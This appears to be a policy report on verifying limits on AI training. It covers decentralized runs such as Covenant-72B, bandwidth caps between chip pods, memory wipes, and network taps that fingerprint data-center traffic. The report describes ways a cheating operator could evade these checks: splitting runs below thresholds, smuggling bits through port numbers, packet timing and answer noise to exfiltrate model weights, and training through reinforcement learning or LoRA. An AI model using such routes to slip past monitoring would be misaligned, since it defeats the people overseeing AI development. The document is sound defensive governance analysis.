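Epoch AI considers the methods good enough for much larger runs and expects computing power to be the main obstacle. It estimated how far decentralized networks could grow by looking at two existing projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, 100 days of training would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Kryś and colleagues warn that this figure is only a rough guide because simulating proteins and training AI are very different kinds of work. Bitcoin's computers cost about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded from such comparisons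 that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that the fast growth could last another three to six years.

The 2026 runs have fallen behind this trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, which finished about 15 months earlier. That is growth of about 5 times a year, the same as at the frontier, whereas growth of 20 times a year would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2026. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B both used fewer operations than Covenant-72B. If frontier training has kept growing at 5 times a year since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use nearly ten times as many operations as Grok 4, or about 10,000 times as many as Covenant-72B.

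Epoch AI may have overestimated the network behind Covenant-72B. In December 2025 it put the network's throughput at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times below the largest AI data centers. The finished run performed 4.8 × 10²³ operations over at least three months, an average of only about 6 × 10¹⁶ per second. The forecast that decentralized runs will not reach the frontier this decade therefore seems likely to hold, unless a wealthy backer pays for far more chips than these projects have attracted. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading startups had raised about $145 million in total.

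### Thresholds and split training runs

Kryś and colleagues name four risks to compute governance. Developers could split up training to stay below a legal threshold, powerful models could spread to more people, and authorities could find training harder to detect and harder to shut down.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, had made the argument about thresholds in late 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. American proposals at the time would have required data centers to verify the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. Ball pointed out that a developer could avoid the checks by splitting a run among several facilities, each providing too little to cross the threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring.

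One of the 17 or so places in the Covenant-72B training run supplied about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP in total, around 3,500 times less than 10²⁶. A customer check set at 10²⁶ would not apply to a contributor of that size. The table shows how many such contributors a developer would need to reach three thresholds in three months, at the same rental price.

| Total FLOP | Peers with eight B200s | Rental cost | Download per peer per round | Time at 4 Gbps |
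|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (ban in the treaty draft) | 35 | $3.8 million | 70 GB | 2 minutes |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 350 | $38 million | 700 GB | 23 minutes |
| 10²⁶ (California's SB 53) | 3,500 | $380 million | 7 TB | 4 hours |

The download grows with the number of peers because each peer collects everyone else's updates. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the download would take longer than the 20 minutes of training before it, even if the model stayed at 72.7 billion parameters, and a developer with that much computing power would want a larger model. A server could combine the updates first, but the run would then depend more heavily on a central machine. By Epoch AI's rule for how adding sites affects training, a run with 3,500 peers would also need nearly three times as much computing as one with 17 to produce an equally good model. A developer who wanted to split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would do better with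 a few dozen larger sites.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think that worries about tracking frontier training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only around a dozen companies own data centers able to supply a frontier run, even one spread across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about customers who rent from several of them. This is convincing for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would need about 28,000 B200s. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 280, and 35 separate rentals of one server each would look like ordinary business. Transformer also reports the argument that small sites would need large fibre projects that are easy to notice, but Covenant-72B's contributors needed no new fibre.

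Ball's argument applies mainly to rules that count computing power at each facility or for each customer. Laws that count a model's total FLOP cover runs split across facilities or customers, but they place their duties on a developer. A model that thousands of strangers trained and owned together might have no obvious developer. Covenant-72B does have one, since Covenant AI organised the run and published the result.

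### Spread, detection and shutdown

Decentralized training has so far added little to what anyone can already download. Covenant-72B matched a model that Meta had released two and a half years earlier. DeepSeek-V3, also free to download, took about seven times as much computing as Covenant-72B, and Marin's open 535-billion-parameter model, which finished pretraining in November 2026 according to Dial, took about five times as much. Marin did not need to recruit strangers to train its model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), published as the run began in September, announced a gift of computing power from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter more if companies stop releasing their models. They also see benefits, because it could give people outside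 the largest companies a share in AI and allow training on private data that never leaves its owner.

How easily a training run can be detected depends on whether its organizers want secrecy. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1's servers synchronized only every 38 minutes and that developers could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern. A peer of eight B200s draws only about 14 kW, so its power use would not reveal it. However, organizers who invite strangers have to advertise. Covenant AI coordinated its run on a public blockchain, from which Lidin and colleagues later counted the participants, and Pluralis has a public dashboard. A developer who wanted to hide would have to rely on a small trusted group and lose the large pool of volunteers that makes decentralized training attractive.

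A fully decentralized network with no central server would be the hardest to shut down. Kryś and colleagues said in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralized, and the 2026 runs were not either. Covenant-72B needed its validator and Cloudflare's storage. Pluralis uses a single program, the Authorizer, to admit every new machine, and saves copies of the training state on its own servers. An order to one or two companies could have stopped either run, at least temporarily.

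Covenant AI's history shows how much such a network can depend on a few people. In April 2026 the company left Bittensor, as reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*. Its founder, Samuel Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of trying to regain control of the project. Steeves started a replacement, Teutonic, and promised a trillion-parameter model, according to The TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* (2026). By August, Teutonic had produced a 10-billion-parameter model through a 70-day contest in which participants tried to improve on the current best version, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* (2026).

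Stopping the organisers does not remove what they have already published. Covenant AI released intermediate versions of its model as well as the final one, so anyone with enough chips could continue training from them. Pluralis wants to prevent this by ensuring that no contributor ever holds the whole model. If that works, outsiders could not copy the model, and a government could not inspect it by seizing one contributor's machine.

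### Export controls

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain effective, because low-communication training changes where chips can be but not how many a developer needs. The runs so far support this. Covenant-72B's contributors used B200s, which American exporters may not send to China without a licence, and the eight chips in each server still needed fast links to one another. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules focus more on chips' memory speed and on the links between chips, which the 2022 rule restricted for a year.

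Consumer GPUs are harder to control, since the 2023 rule exempts most of them. Pluralis's 330 machines produced 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in 40 days. A network would need about 42,000 such machines to match DeepSeek-V3 in the same time, assuming no efficiency loss from adding participants. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, so a popular project might find enough volunteers. A run the size of Grok 4 would need more than six million machines.

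## Limiting bandwidth between servers to allow inference but not training

Export controls determine who can buy powerful chips. A government could instead allow a sale on the condition that the buyer uses the chips to run finished models and not to train large new ones. An interconnect limit might enforce that condition, because it slows the links between groups of chips without slowing the fast links inside each group.

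### From fixed sets to networking equipment

Kulp and colleagues proposed this in a 2024 RAND paper on governance mechanisms built into hardware. Their "fixed set" is a small number of chips with fast links to one another, which the manufacturer would build so that nobody could easily connect them to other chips. An American policy proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, lists fixed sets and deliberate bandwidth bottlenecks among the ways to prevent unauthorised training on exported chips.

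Restrictions built in at the factory don't affect chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes limiting the network around the chips instead. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published the treaty draft. An operator would divide a data center into pods of about 128 chips, each connected to the outside through equipment with a physical switch. The switch would either allow the usual speed of around 400 Gbps or limit the connection to about 1 Mbps.

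Inspectors can check the switch on random visits and watch it by camera between visits. They also have to check that nobody has tampered with the approved cables and that the pod has no other way to communicate. A wireless connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for some forms of distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals. Inspectors would not need to see the operator's code, data or model parameters, which governments might guard as closely as military secrets.

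Operators could fit this equipment to existing data centers, and a treaty body could change the limits as training methods change. But a government leaving the treaty could remove the equipment almost as quickly as operators installed it, while a fixed set would be harder to undo.

### The calculation behind a 1 Mbps limit

Scher and Thiergart based their numbers on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. In much of its pretraining, each copy of the model ran on 128 H100s and took about 6.2 seconds per step. At two bytes per value, the gradient is about 810 GB, so a pod that held one copy would need

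810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s

in each direction. Inference needs only tokens. Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of input per second. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token, and a pod of 128 chips needs

5,000 tokens/s × (128 ÷ 16) × 17 bits ≈ 85 KB/s

A model writes answers about five times slower than it reads input, so writing would need only 17 KB/s. Ordinary training therefore needs 1.5 million times the bandwidth of inference. However, a developer facing a bandwidth limit would switch to low-communication training methods, so the calculation also has to account for those.

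Published experiments suggested that sites could train for at least 100 steps between exchanges. Another experiment had compressed gradients 117-fold. Scher and Thiergart combined the two as a factor of 100 each:

8.1 GB every 620 s ≈ 13.1 MB/s

They call this adjustment rough. The experiments with many local steps used models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and the compression result came from fine-tuning an existing model. Low-communication training still needs about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference. They set the limit at 1 Mbps (125 KB/s), which is about 1.5 times what inference needs and a hundredth of what low-communication training needs. At that limit, a three-month training run would take about 25 years.

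They also checked pipeline parallelism, with pods passing intermediate results to one another. Even for an unusually narrow model that represents each token by 5,000 numbers of 16 bits, the link could carry only

1,000,000 bits/s ÷ (5,000 × 16 bits) = 12.5 tokens per second

Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250. Meta's actual training run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

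The bandwidth limit would also prevent legitimate operators from putting a new model into service, because sending an 810 GB model at 125 KB/s takes about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would let a pod switch to high speed occasionally for large transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would need to control what is sent during these periods, a detail Scher and Thiergart left to later work.

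The limit is also based on 2024 hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use what they consider a generous figure of 10,000 tokens per second per chip, about 32 times the rate in Scher and Thiergart's calculation. At two bytes per token, a pod of 128 chips running at that rate would need 2.6 MB/s, or about 20 Mbps. A 1 Mbps limit would leave most of the pod's capacity unused.

### The July 2026 prototype

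Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on hardware under Scher's supervision, through a training programme for AI safety researchers. They used two servers with two A100 chips each, connected by a 100 Gbps Ethernet link. A monitoring program on each server counted the data the server sent and received. A central database collected the counts every 15 seconds, and an alarm went off if the traffic was too high.

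Under this procedure, a verifier supplies the monitoring software and proposes a bandwidth limit, by default between 1 and 10 Mbps. The prover, who operates the data center, installs the software, promises that it covers every link between servers, and can negotiate a higher limit for unusual services. The verifier then checks the reported traffic against the limit.

When Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran ordinary training on an 8-billion-parameter model and a small mixture-of-experts model, traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. Text inference with a 70-billion-parameter model stayed near 10 KB/s. Of the inference workloads, image generation came closest to the alarm threshold of 1 MB/s, peaking at about 700 KB/s for 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images at one request every two seconds. Five-second video clips took so long to generate that they used less bandwidth than the images.

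They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. This cut the data sent between the servers from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still appeared as regular spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, and the alarm flagged the run.

Such a run is easier to detect than to slow down. Under a cap of 1 MB/s, transferring 100 GB would have taken about 28 hours, while the ordinary run would have moved 10 TB at around 2 GB/s in about an hour and a half. That suggests a slowdown of roughly twenty times, well short of the hundredfold that Scher and Thiergart wanted, though a test with one small model is weak evidence about larger ones.

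The image results also suggest that a busier service could set off an alarm. A server that sustained 700 KB/s for an hour would send about 2.5 GB, exceeding the 2 GB an hour that triggers the prototype's second alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that limits should depend on what a cluster does, including how many requests it handles and how large the outputs are.

Loading a model also exceeded the threshold. Two suggested solutions are to allow rare bursts of traffic or to send the parameters through a server that the verifier trusts, which could check that the operator is loading an approved model.

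### Who controls the measurement

In the prototype, the prover's own machines measure and report the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and consider it suitable only for building confidence within one country. A company could use it to show customers or a regulator that it is keeping a voluntary promise, but a government could not rely on it to detect cheating by a rival state.

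They recommend stronger evidence from secure hardware, such as a chip that can cryptographically confirm which software is running. The British engineering company Amodo has taken a step in this direction. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, in 2026 it built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual compute trays, the units that slide into a server rack. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. A separate device is easier to inspect than software spread across a cluster, and it can enforce a cap as well as report a breach. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider Amodo's result further evidence that the limits are practical.

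A separate device solves only part of the problem if the prover owns it. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design from Lucid Computing, a company that works on verifying how AI chips are used, suggests that two rival parties could each build a limiter and install both on the same link, so that each party would need to trust only its own. Limiters do not read the data, so the operator can encrypt everything that passes through them.

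Every other route out of the pod must also be closed. The prototype monitored only the main network link and the connections inside each server. A real system would also have to cover the management network and any extra network cards, and inspectors would have to look for hidden equipment. None of this depends on AI research, and engineers already secure other sensitive facilities in similar ways, but the cost of doing this for hundreds of thousands of chips is unknown.

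### How much bandwidth a real service needs

Lucid Computing estimates much higher traffic than Scher and Thiergart did. It assumes a pod is one rack of 72 Blackwell chips serving a model of 6 trillion parameters, its guess at the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Such a rack could process about 450,000 input tokens per second, which is 1.8 MB/s as plain text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and formatting. If customers send many images, incoming traffic could reach 30 to 60 MB/s. Lucid therefore recommends a cap of 1 Gbps in each direction, averaged over a minute.

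A cap that allows 30 to 60 MB/s also allows the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for low-communication training. Their calculation used a smaller model and older chips, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show how much the choice of cap matters. The last column gives the slowdown that bandwidth alone would cause in Scher and Thiergart's low-communication run of Llama 3.1 405B.

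| Proposal | Pod | Cap | Time to send a 1.34 TB gradient | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 1 Mbps | 124 days | About 100 times |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s, in the test | 8 Mbps (1 MB/s) | 16 days | About 13 times |
| Lucid Computing | 72 Blackwell chips | 1 Gbps | 3 hours | None |

Scher and Thiergart anticipated the difficulty with images and video, and suggested that many pods could be limited to text while pods that work with larger files would face closer oversight. The text-only limit would be more restrictive now than in 2024, when it was a minor constraint, because many AI agents work from screenshots. An agreement could still reserve separate pods for those agents.

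Lucid adds two other obstacles to make up for its looser cap. The first is limited memory. A rack of this kind has 13.5 TB of fast memory, enough to hold the 6-trillion-parameter model for inference. Training a model ten times as large would take at least 480 TB, so no rack could hold the full copy that the usual forms of low-communication training require. The second is a router that sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod. Pods could receive data only through this router, which would make it hard for one pod to pass intermediate results to a specific other pod.

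Lucid Computing estimates that, with these additions, training the larger model would need at least 350 times as many chips or take at least 350 times as long. The estimate comes from an appendix that Anthropic's Claude wrote, and it uses assumptions that favour a cheating operator. Nobody has yet built the system or tried to attack it. A cap of 10 Gbps would cut the estimate to a tenth.

Under this design, AI agents would also have to search the web and run code on machines outside the pod. Lucid expects ordinary text services to adapt with modest changes, but engineers could no longer fine-tune models or debug software interactively inside a pod. A company would need other, unrestricted chips for research, and inspectors would need another way to monitor those.

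### Training inside a single pod

Limits on the links between pods cannot stop a developer from training a model inside a single pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge this, and Lucid says its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the current frontier. The effectiveness of these limits therefore depends on how large a model a developer can train in one pod.

At full speed, the 128 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's pod would perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty draft's ban on training runs, in about three months. Newer chips shorten that. Lucid assumes that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips can sustain 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in training, or 40 percent of its theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate,

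10²⁴ ÷ (2.88 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 40 days

The rack would take about four and a half months to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would take about 13 months to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 11 years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. Real training might well run at less than half the speed these times assume, as DeepSeek's did relative to its chips' 8-bit limit. DeepSeek-V3 would also fit in the rack's memory, since training it takes 5.4 TB of the available 13.5 TB by Lucid's lowest estimate of eight bytes per parameter.

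Limits on bandwidth between pods could therefore help enforce a ceiling near the frontier, but not the treaty draft's much lower one. Smaller pods would help, and Scher and Thiergart say pods should not be much larger than efficient inference requires. But a rack that can serve the largest current models already has a great deal of computing power, and each new generation of chips increases it.

Periodic memory wipes could make training inside a pod harder. A training run builds up its result in memory over weeks, so daily wipes would destroy its progress unless the operator could move the result out first. Moving 5.4 TB would take about two months at 1 MB/s but 12 hours at Lucid's 1 Gbps, so wipes would work much better with a tight bandwidth cap.

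Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes initial experiments with H200 chips. The verifier sends a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. Correct answers show that the machine has stored the data, leaving no room for anything else.

Amodo Design estimates that wiping the working memory of a compute tray in a modern Blackwell system would take 43 minutes, so a daily wipe would take up about 3 percent of the tray's time. Disks are much slower to wipe. Writing to a 1 TB disk took an hour and 35 minutes, and a system with 15 TB of storage could need more than a day. Amodo is considering whether data centers could keep storage separate from the chips, which would leave less to wipe. After each wipe, the pod would have to reload its model,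 which would require the supervised high-speed window that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

### Reinforcement learning and partial fine-tuning

The argument for interconnect limits depends on training and inference being different activities, but reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The pods that generate attempts at tasks would behave much like pods serving customers, so a cap designed not to slow customer service would not slow this part of training either.

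A cap would still delay sending new parameters to those pods. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a compressed update of 13 to 22 GB would take 29 to 49 hours to send at 1 Mbps, so a developer could update the model only every day or two. A looser cap would shorten the delay proportionally. A cap would also hinder the chips that calculate the updates if they filled more than one pod.

Scher and Thiergart raised a similar objection in 2024. They noted that developers might come to spend most of their training compute on generating high-quality synthetic data and little on updating the model. A bandwidth limit would not slow that generation. They wrote that the limits would have to change along with development practices, and that some changes might make the limits ineffective. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which strengthens the objection.

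Partial fine-tuning also avoids most of the traffic. In methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), developers adjust a small set of values and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so the servers have far less to synchronize. This cannot produce a frontier model from scratch, but it can add abilities to an existing one. Bandwidth limits would therefore do little to enforce the treaty draft's rule on further training of existing models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both methods to future work and concede that the limits may fail against them.

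This may be acceptable for an agreement that bans only large new pretraining runs. A government that wants to stop models from improving at all would also have to monitor what the chips do during inference.

### Improvements in low-communication training

Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that further advances could reduce the bandwidth needed for distributed training to below the limits. Scher and Thiergart think that researchers are unlikely to entirely close the gap between the bandwidth needed to send gradients during training and tokens during inference, though the limits might have to fall over time.

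The large public runs of 2026 have not yet overtaken their allowance for progress. They assumed that low-communication methods would cut traffic 10,000-fold compared with ordinary training in 16-bit values. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged updates every 30 steps, at about a 73rd of the 16-bit size:

30 × 73 ≈ 2,200

That is within a factor of five of the paper's assumption, and it came from a run 16 months after the paper was published. The quality lost to such heavy compression is unknown, especially for a run with hundreds or thousands of pods.

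A verifier can at most leave a wide margin and revise the limit often. A cap of 1 Mbps leaves such a margin, since it is about a hundredth of the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart's efficient training run needs. Raising the cap to accommodate images, longer prompts or faster chips shrinks that margin. A developer might also accept a slow run, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider this a minor concern as long as the limits slow training by roughly a hundredfold.

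### What a production test would have to show

Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the next step is a test on representative hardware. Their four A100s communicated inside each server at about 32 GB/s, around a twentieth of the speed in a server with NVLink, and no model ran across more than a few chips. A useful test would need several full pods of current chips, with each pod serving a model large enough to fill it.

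A test of the cap would first have to measure real customer traffic at busy times over weeks. Large services often read prompts on some machines and write answers on others, which requires passing large intermediate results between them. The prototype did not include this split. A tight cap could severely degrade the service if those results have to cross between pods, so engineers would have to show that they can keep them inside a pod without losing much speed. The test would also have to include images, video and the loading of new models.

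Some legitimate work fits neither category. Companies use a lot of chip time for experiments, and some customers use AI chips for tasks such as weather simulation. Operators would have to either move this work to separately monitored machines or show that it can run under the bandwidth cap.

The harder half of the test is measuring how much the limits slow training. A skilled team with full knowledge of the limits should try to train a model under them, using the best available methods, including reinforcement learning and partial fine-tuning. The team should report how much longer it needs to bring the model to a given level of ability than it would on an unrestricted cluster. Counting bytes is not enough, since a method that sends less data may also learn less from each step. Scher and Thiergart's goal of a hundredfold slowdown is a standard for judging the result.

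Other specialists would have to attack the measurement on devices that the operator does not control and confirm that no link goes uncounted. The verifier also needs a way to calculate a suitable limit in advance. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their limit mainly from their own results and by looking at graphs. If every operator had to repeat that process, it would be slow and easy to dispute. Lucid Computing plans to build its system on a partner's cluster in the coming months so that attackers can test it.

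## Checking the traffic that enters and leaves a data center

A bandwidth cap limits how much data crosses a link, regardless of what the data is. A verifier with a record of the data could check it against the operator's account of what the chips were doing. Few operators would hand over such a record, because it would contain customers' messages, business secrets and sometimes a model's parameters.

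*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check a data center's traffic without showing the verifier the data. A Secure Gateway Device, which exists only as a design, would fingerprint all traffic between the data center and the outside world. The verifier would hold the fingerprints and the operator would keep the data. The verifier could later pick any fingerprint and demand a check of the matching data in a closed facility.

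### At the edge of the site

Engineers call traffic between a data center and the outside world north-south traffic, and traffic among the machines inside it east-west traffic. North-south traffic is much lighter, because a site that serves customers mostly sends out text. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates it at less than 1 Gbps for 256 chips of the H100 generation and about 600 Gbps for a site with 200,000. Equipment for 100 times that traffic would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

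Customers' requests arrive encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the site decrypts them and passes them to the servers. The device would sit just behind this gateway, where the traffic is readable. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device would fingerprint the encrypted version, and the operator would keep the keys for later checks. A large site would probably need many devices, perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips.

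### Fingerprints instead of data

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a 32-byte string that a standard formula computes from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The device would compute one hash for each block of packets and send only the hashes to the verifier.

Suppose a block has 150 packets of one token each, and the model writes two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator records this, and if the verifier asks about that hash, the operator gives the closed facility both prompts and the 150 tokens.

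The operator has to store everything that the device fingerprints. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each token, Cankaya and colleagues calculate

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB/s

or about 1,260 PB a year (a petabyte is 1,000 TB). Hard drives for that amount would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a site. Nearly all of the volume is packaging, so an operator who stored only the tokens, at two bytes each, would need about a hundredth of the space.

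The verifier would receive hashes and note when they arrived, but would see no prompts, answers, code or parameters. The number of hashes would probably show how busy the site was. A dishonest verifier might also try to guess the data behind a hash. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the match. The designers estimate that a specialised chip could identify meaningful text of up to about seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together removes this risk.

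### Hidden messages and untrusted chips

Hashing the content of packets leaves other ways to smuggle information. For example, whoever opens a connection can choose its port number. An accomplice outside who picks port 5000 or 5001 sends one bit into the site with each request, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 requests per second. Connections opened from inside could each carry about 15 bits out of the site. The timing and order of packets can also carry a message.

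The device would therefore hold packets for a short time, about 10 milliseconds in one example, and release them on a fixed schedule. It would also overwrite every free field, such as the port number, with a random value. Whoever chose these values could also use them to send messages, so the two sides would generate them together. Each side picks a random number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random if at least one side chose at random, so neither side can control it alone.

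The two sides might also distrust each other's chips, since a manufacturer can hide a flaw so deep in a chip that even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, according to Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The Secure Gateway Device relies instead on optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that send a copy of a light signal down a second fibre. They contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them. The hashes would take this route:

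1. The verifier's processor computes the hashes and sends them out.
2. The operator's processor receives them and passes them on at its own times, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light.
3. A splitter gives the operator a copy. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own data to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. Another splitter returns the forwarded hashes to the verifier's processor, which confirms that the operator has not changed them.

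Each side needs to trust only its own processor.

### Sampling and re-running records

The verifier does not have to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier picks *k* at random, each pick misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*. All *k* picks miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks give

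1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 1 − 0.04 = 0.96

or a 96 percent chance. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the site. If each record holds 150 tokens, 3,200 records contain 480,000 tokens, which the site in the storage example produces in about 2.4 milliseconds.

Rarer violations take more checks to find. If false records made up 0.01 percent of the total, the verifier would need 32,000 checks. A one-time export of a 1 TB model would be less than a millionth of a year's 1,260 PB of traffic, and finding it with the same probability would take about four million random checks. The verifier could shorten the search if the operator labelled blocks of hashes by type, such as answers or file transfers, because it could then concentrate on the large transfers.

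To check a record, the closed facility first confirms that the operator's data produces the recorded hash. It then reruns the declared model on the same prompt and compares the answers. A later stage would test whether the work was allowed, but Cankaya and colleagues leave that question to others.

The proposed checking facility is a separate cluster, which Cankaya's system overview places inside the operator's own site so that confidential data never leaves. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each supply a small cluster. All three would repeat the same work, and a result would be released only if they agreed. Each cluster can pass the heavy calculations to ordinary AI chips without giving them the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised chip could not simply repeat it.

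An operator who cannot supply the data behind a hash fails the check. A rerun that gives a different answer from the recorded one is harder to interpret, because the same model can give slightly different results depending on which other requests it is processing at the same time. If one accurate record in a thousand failed to reproduce, each round of 3,200 checks would produce about three false alarms. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate them.

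A verifier that tolerates small differences also gives a cheater room to hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips,

200,000 × 2,000 tokens/s × 0.1 bits = 40 Mbps

which is enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which the site runs at full capacity and the cheater controls every answer, but it is by far the largest leak they identify. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, would carry only about a thousand bits a day. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would shrink the larger leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in 2026.

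### What the record would show about training

The device would not stop a secret training run, because the gradients of a run inside one site never leave the site. It would fingerprint the training data on the way in and the finished model on the way out. If a developer kept the model inside and used it to answer requests, the declared model could not reproduce the answers. The developer could still use the model for secret work inside the site and send out only very short results.

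Re-running declared work from its records also shows how much computing power it needs. If it accounts for nearly all the available chip time, little is left for a secret run. This check requires an independent count of the chips and a measure of how heavily they were used. Without the usage measure, a site could claim its chips were half idle at night and use them for a large secret run.

Taps would help with reinforcement learning, which bandwidth caps handle badly. A tap around each pod would fingerprint the prompts, the answers and every new set of parameters the pod loaded, so anyone who checked the records could see frequent updates to the model. For inference, Cankaya suggests boundaries around as few as several hundred chips. Conventional training needs a boundary around the whole cluster, or additional taps inside it.

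The design works less well for training across several sites, because gradients would cross the boundary at every step. Even 16 Pbps, the low end of Meta's range for one pair of regions, is more than 250 times what the $885,000 of equipment could handle. Governments could instead treat two sites as one, but inspectors would then have to guard the fibre between them.

### Taps between servers and other layers of checks

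*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists network taps as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. The paper considers rules on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, so small runs fall outside its scope.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
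| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared uses | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use, and trusted machines re-run declared work to see if it explains the total | Needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
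| Interviews of staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The Secure Gateway Device belongs to the second layer, though it sits farther out than the taps between chips that Baker and colleagues describe. It also uses re-running, which comes from the third layer. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect that a determined state could evade the layers that rely on chips and devices until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation than those layers.

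Taps between servers would capture traffic that a device at the edge of the data center misses. Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to storage would cost 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the price of a data center. These taps would show which datasets and models the chips loaded and when the chips saved a copy of a model in training. Taps on the links between groups of chips would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent and could capture gradients directly. These links carry far too much data to store, so the taps would save random samples.

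Taps inside the building also miss some traffic. The fastest links in a modern rack use copper, and a passive splitter cannot copy the traffic on them. Google connects more than 9,000 of its TPU chips in one pod, and Cankaya notes that a frontier training run could finish there without sending traffic past a tap between pods. DeepSeek-V3's training run used 2,048 chips, less than a quarter of the number in such a pod.

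Engineers have begun to build physical taps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit a 2025 prototype to Ulyssean and a 2026 one to Amodo. Ulyssean is a startup that makes software and hardware for AI data centers, according to its investor Entrepreneur First. Stock exchanges have used taps for longer. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses dozens of them to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, because traders have reasons to hide what they do and regulators want complete records. However, those taps do not have to keep the data secret from the regulator.

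### Outgoing-traffic limits that protect models

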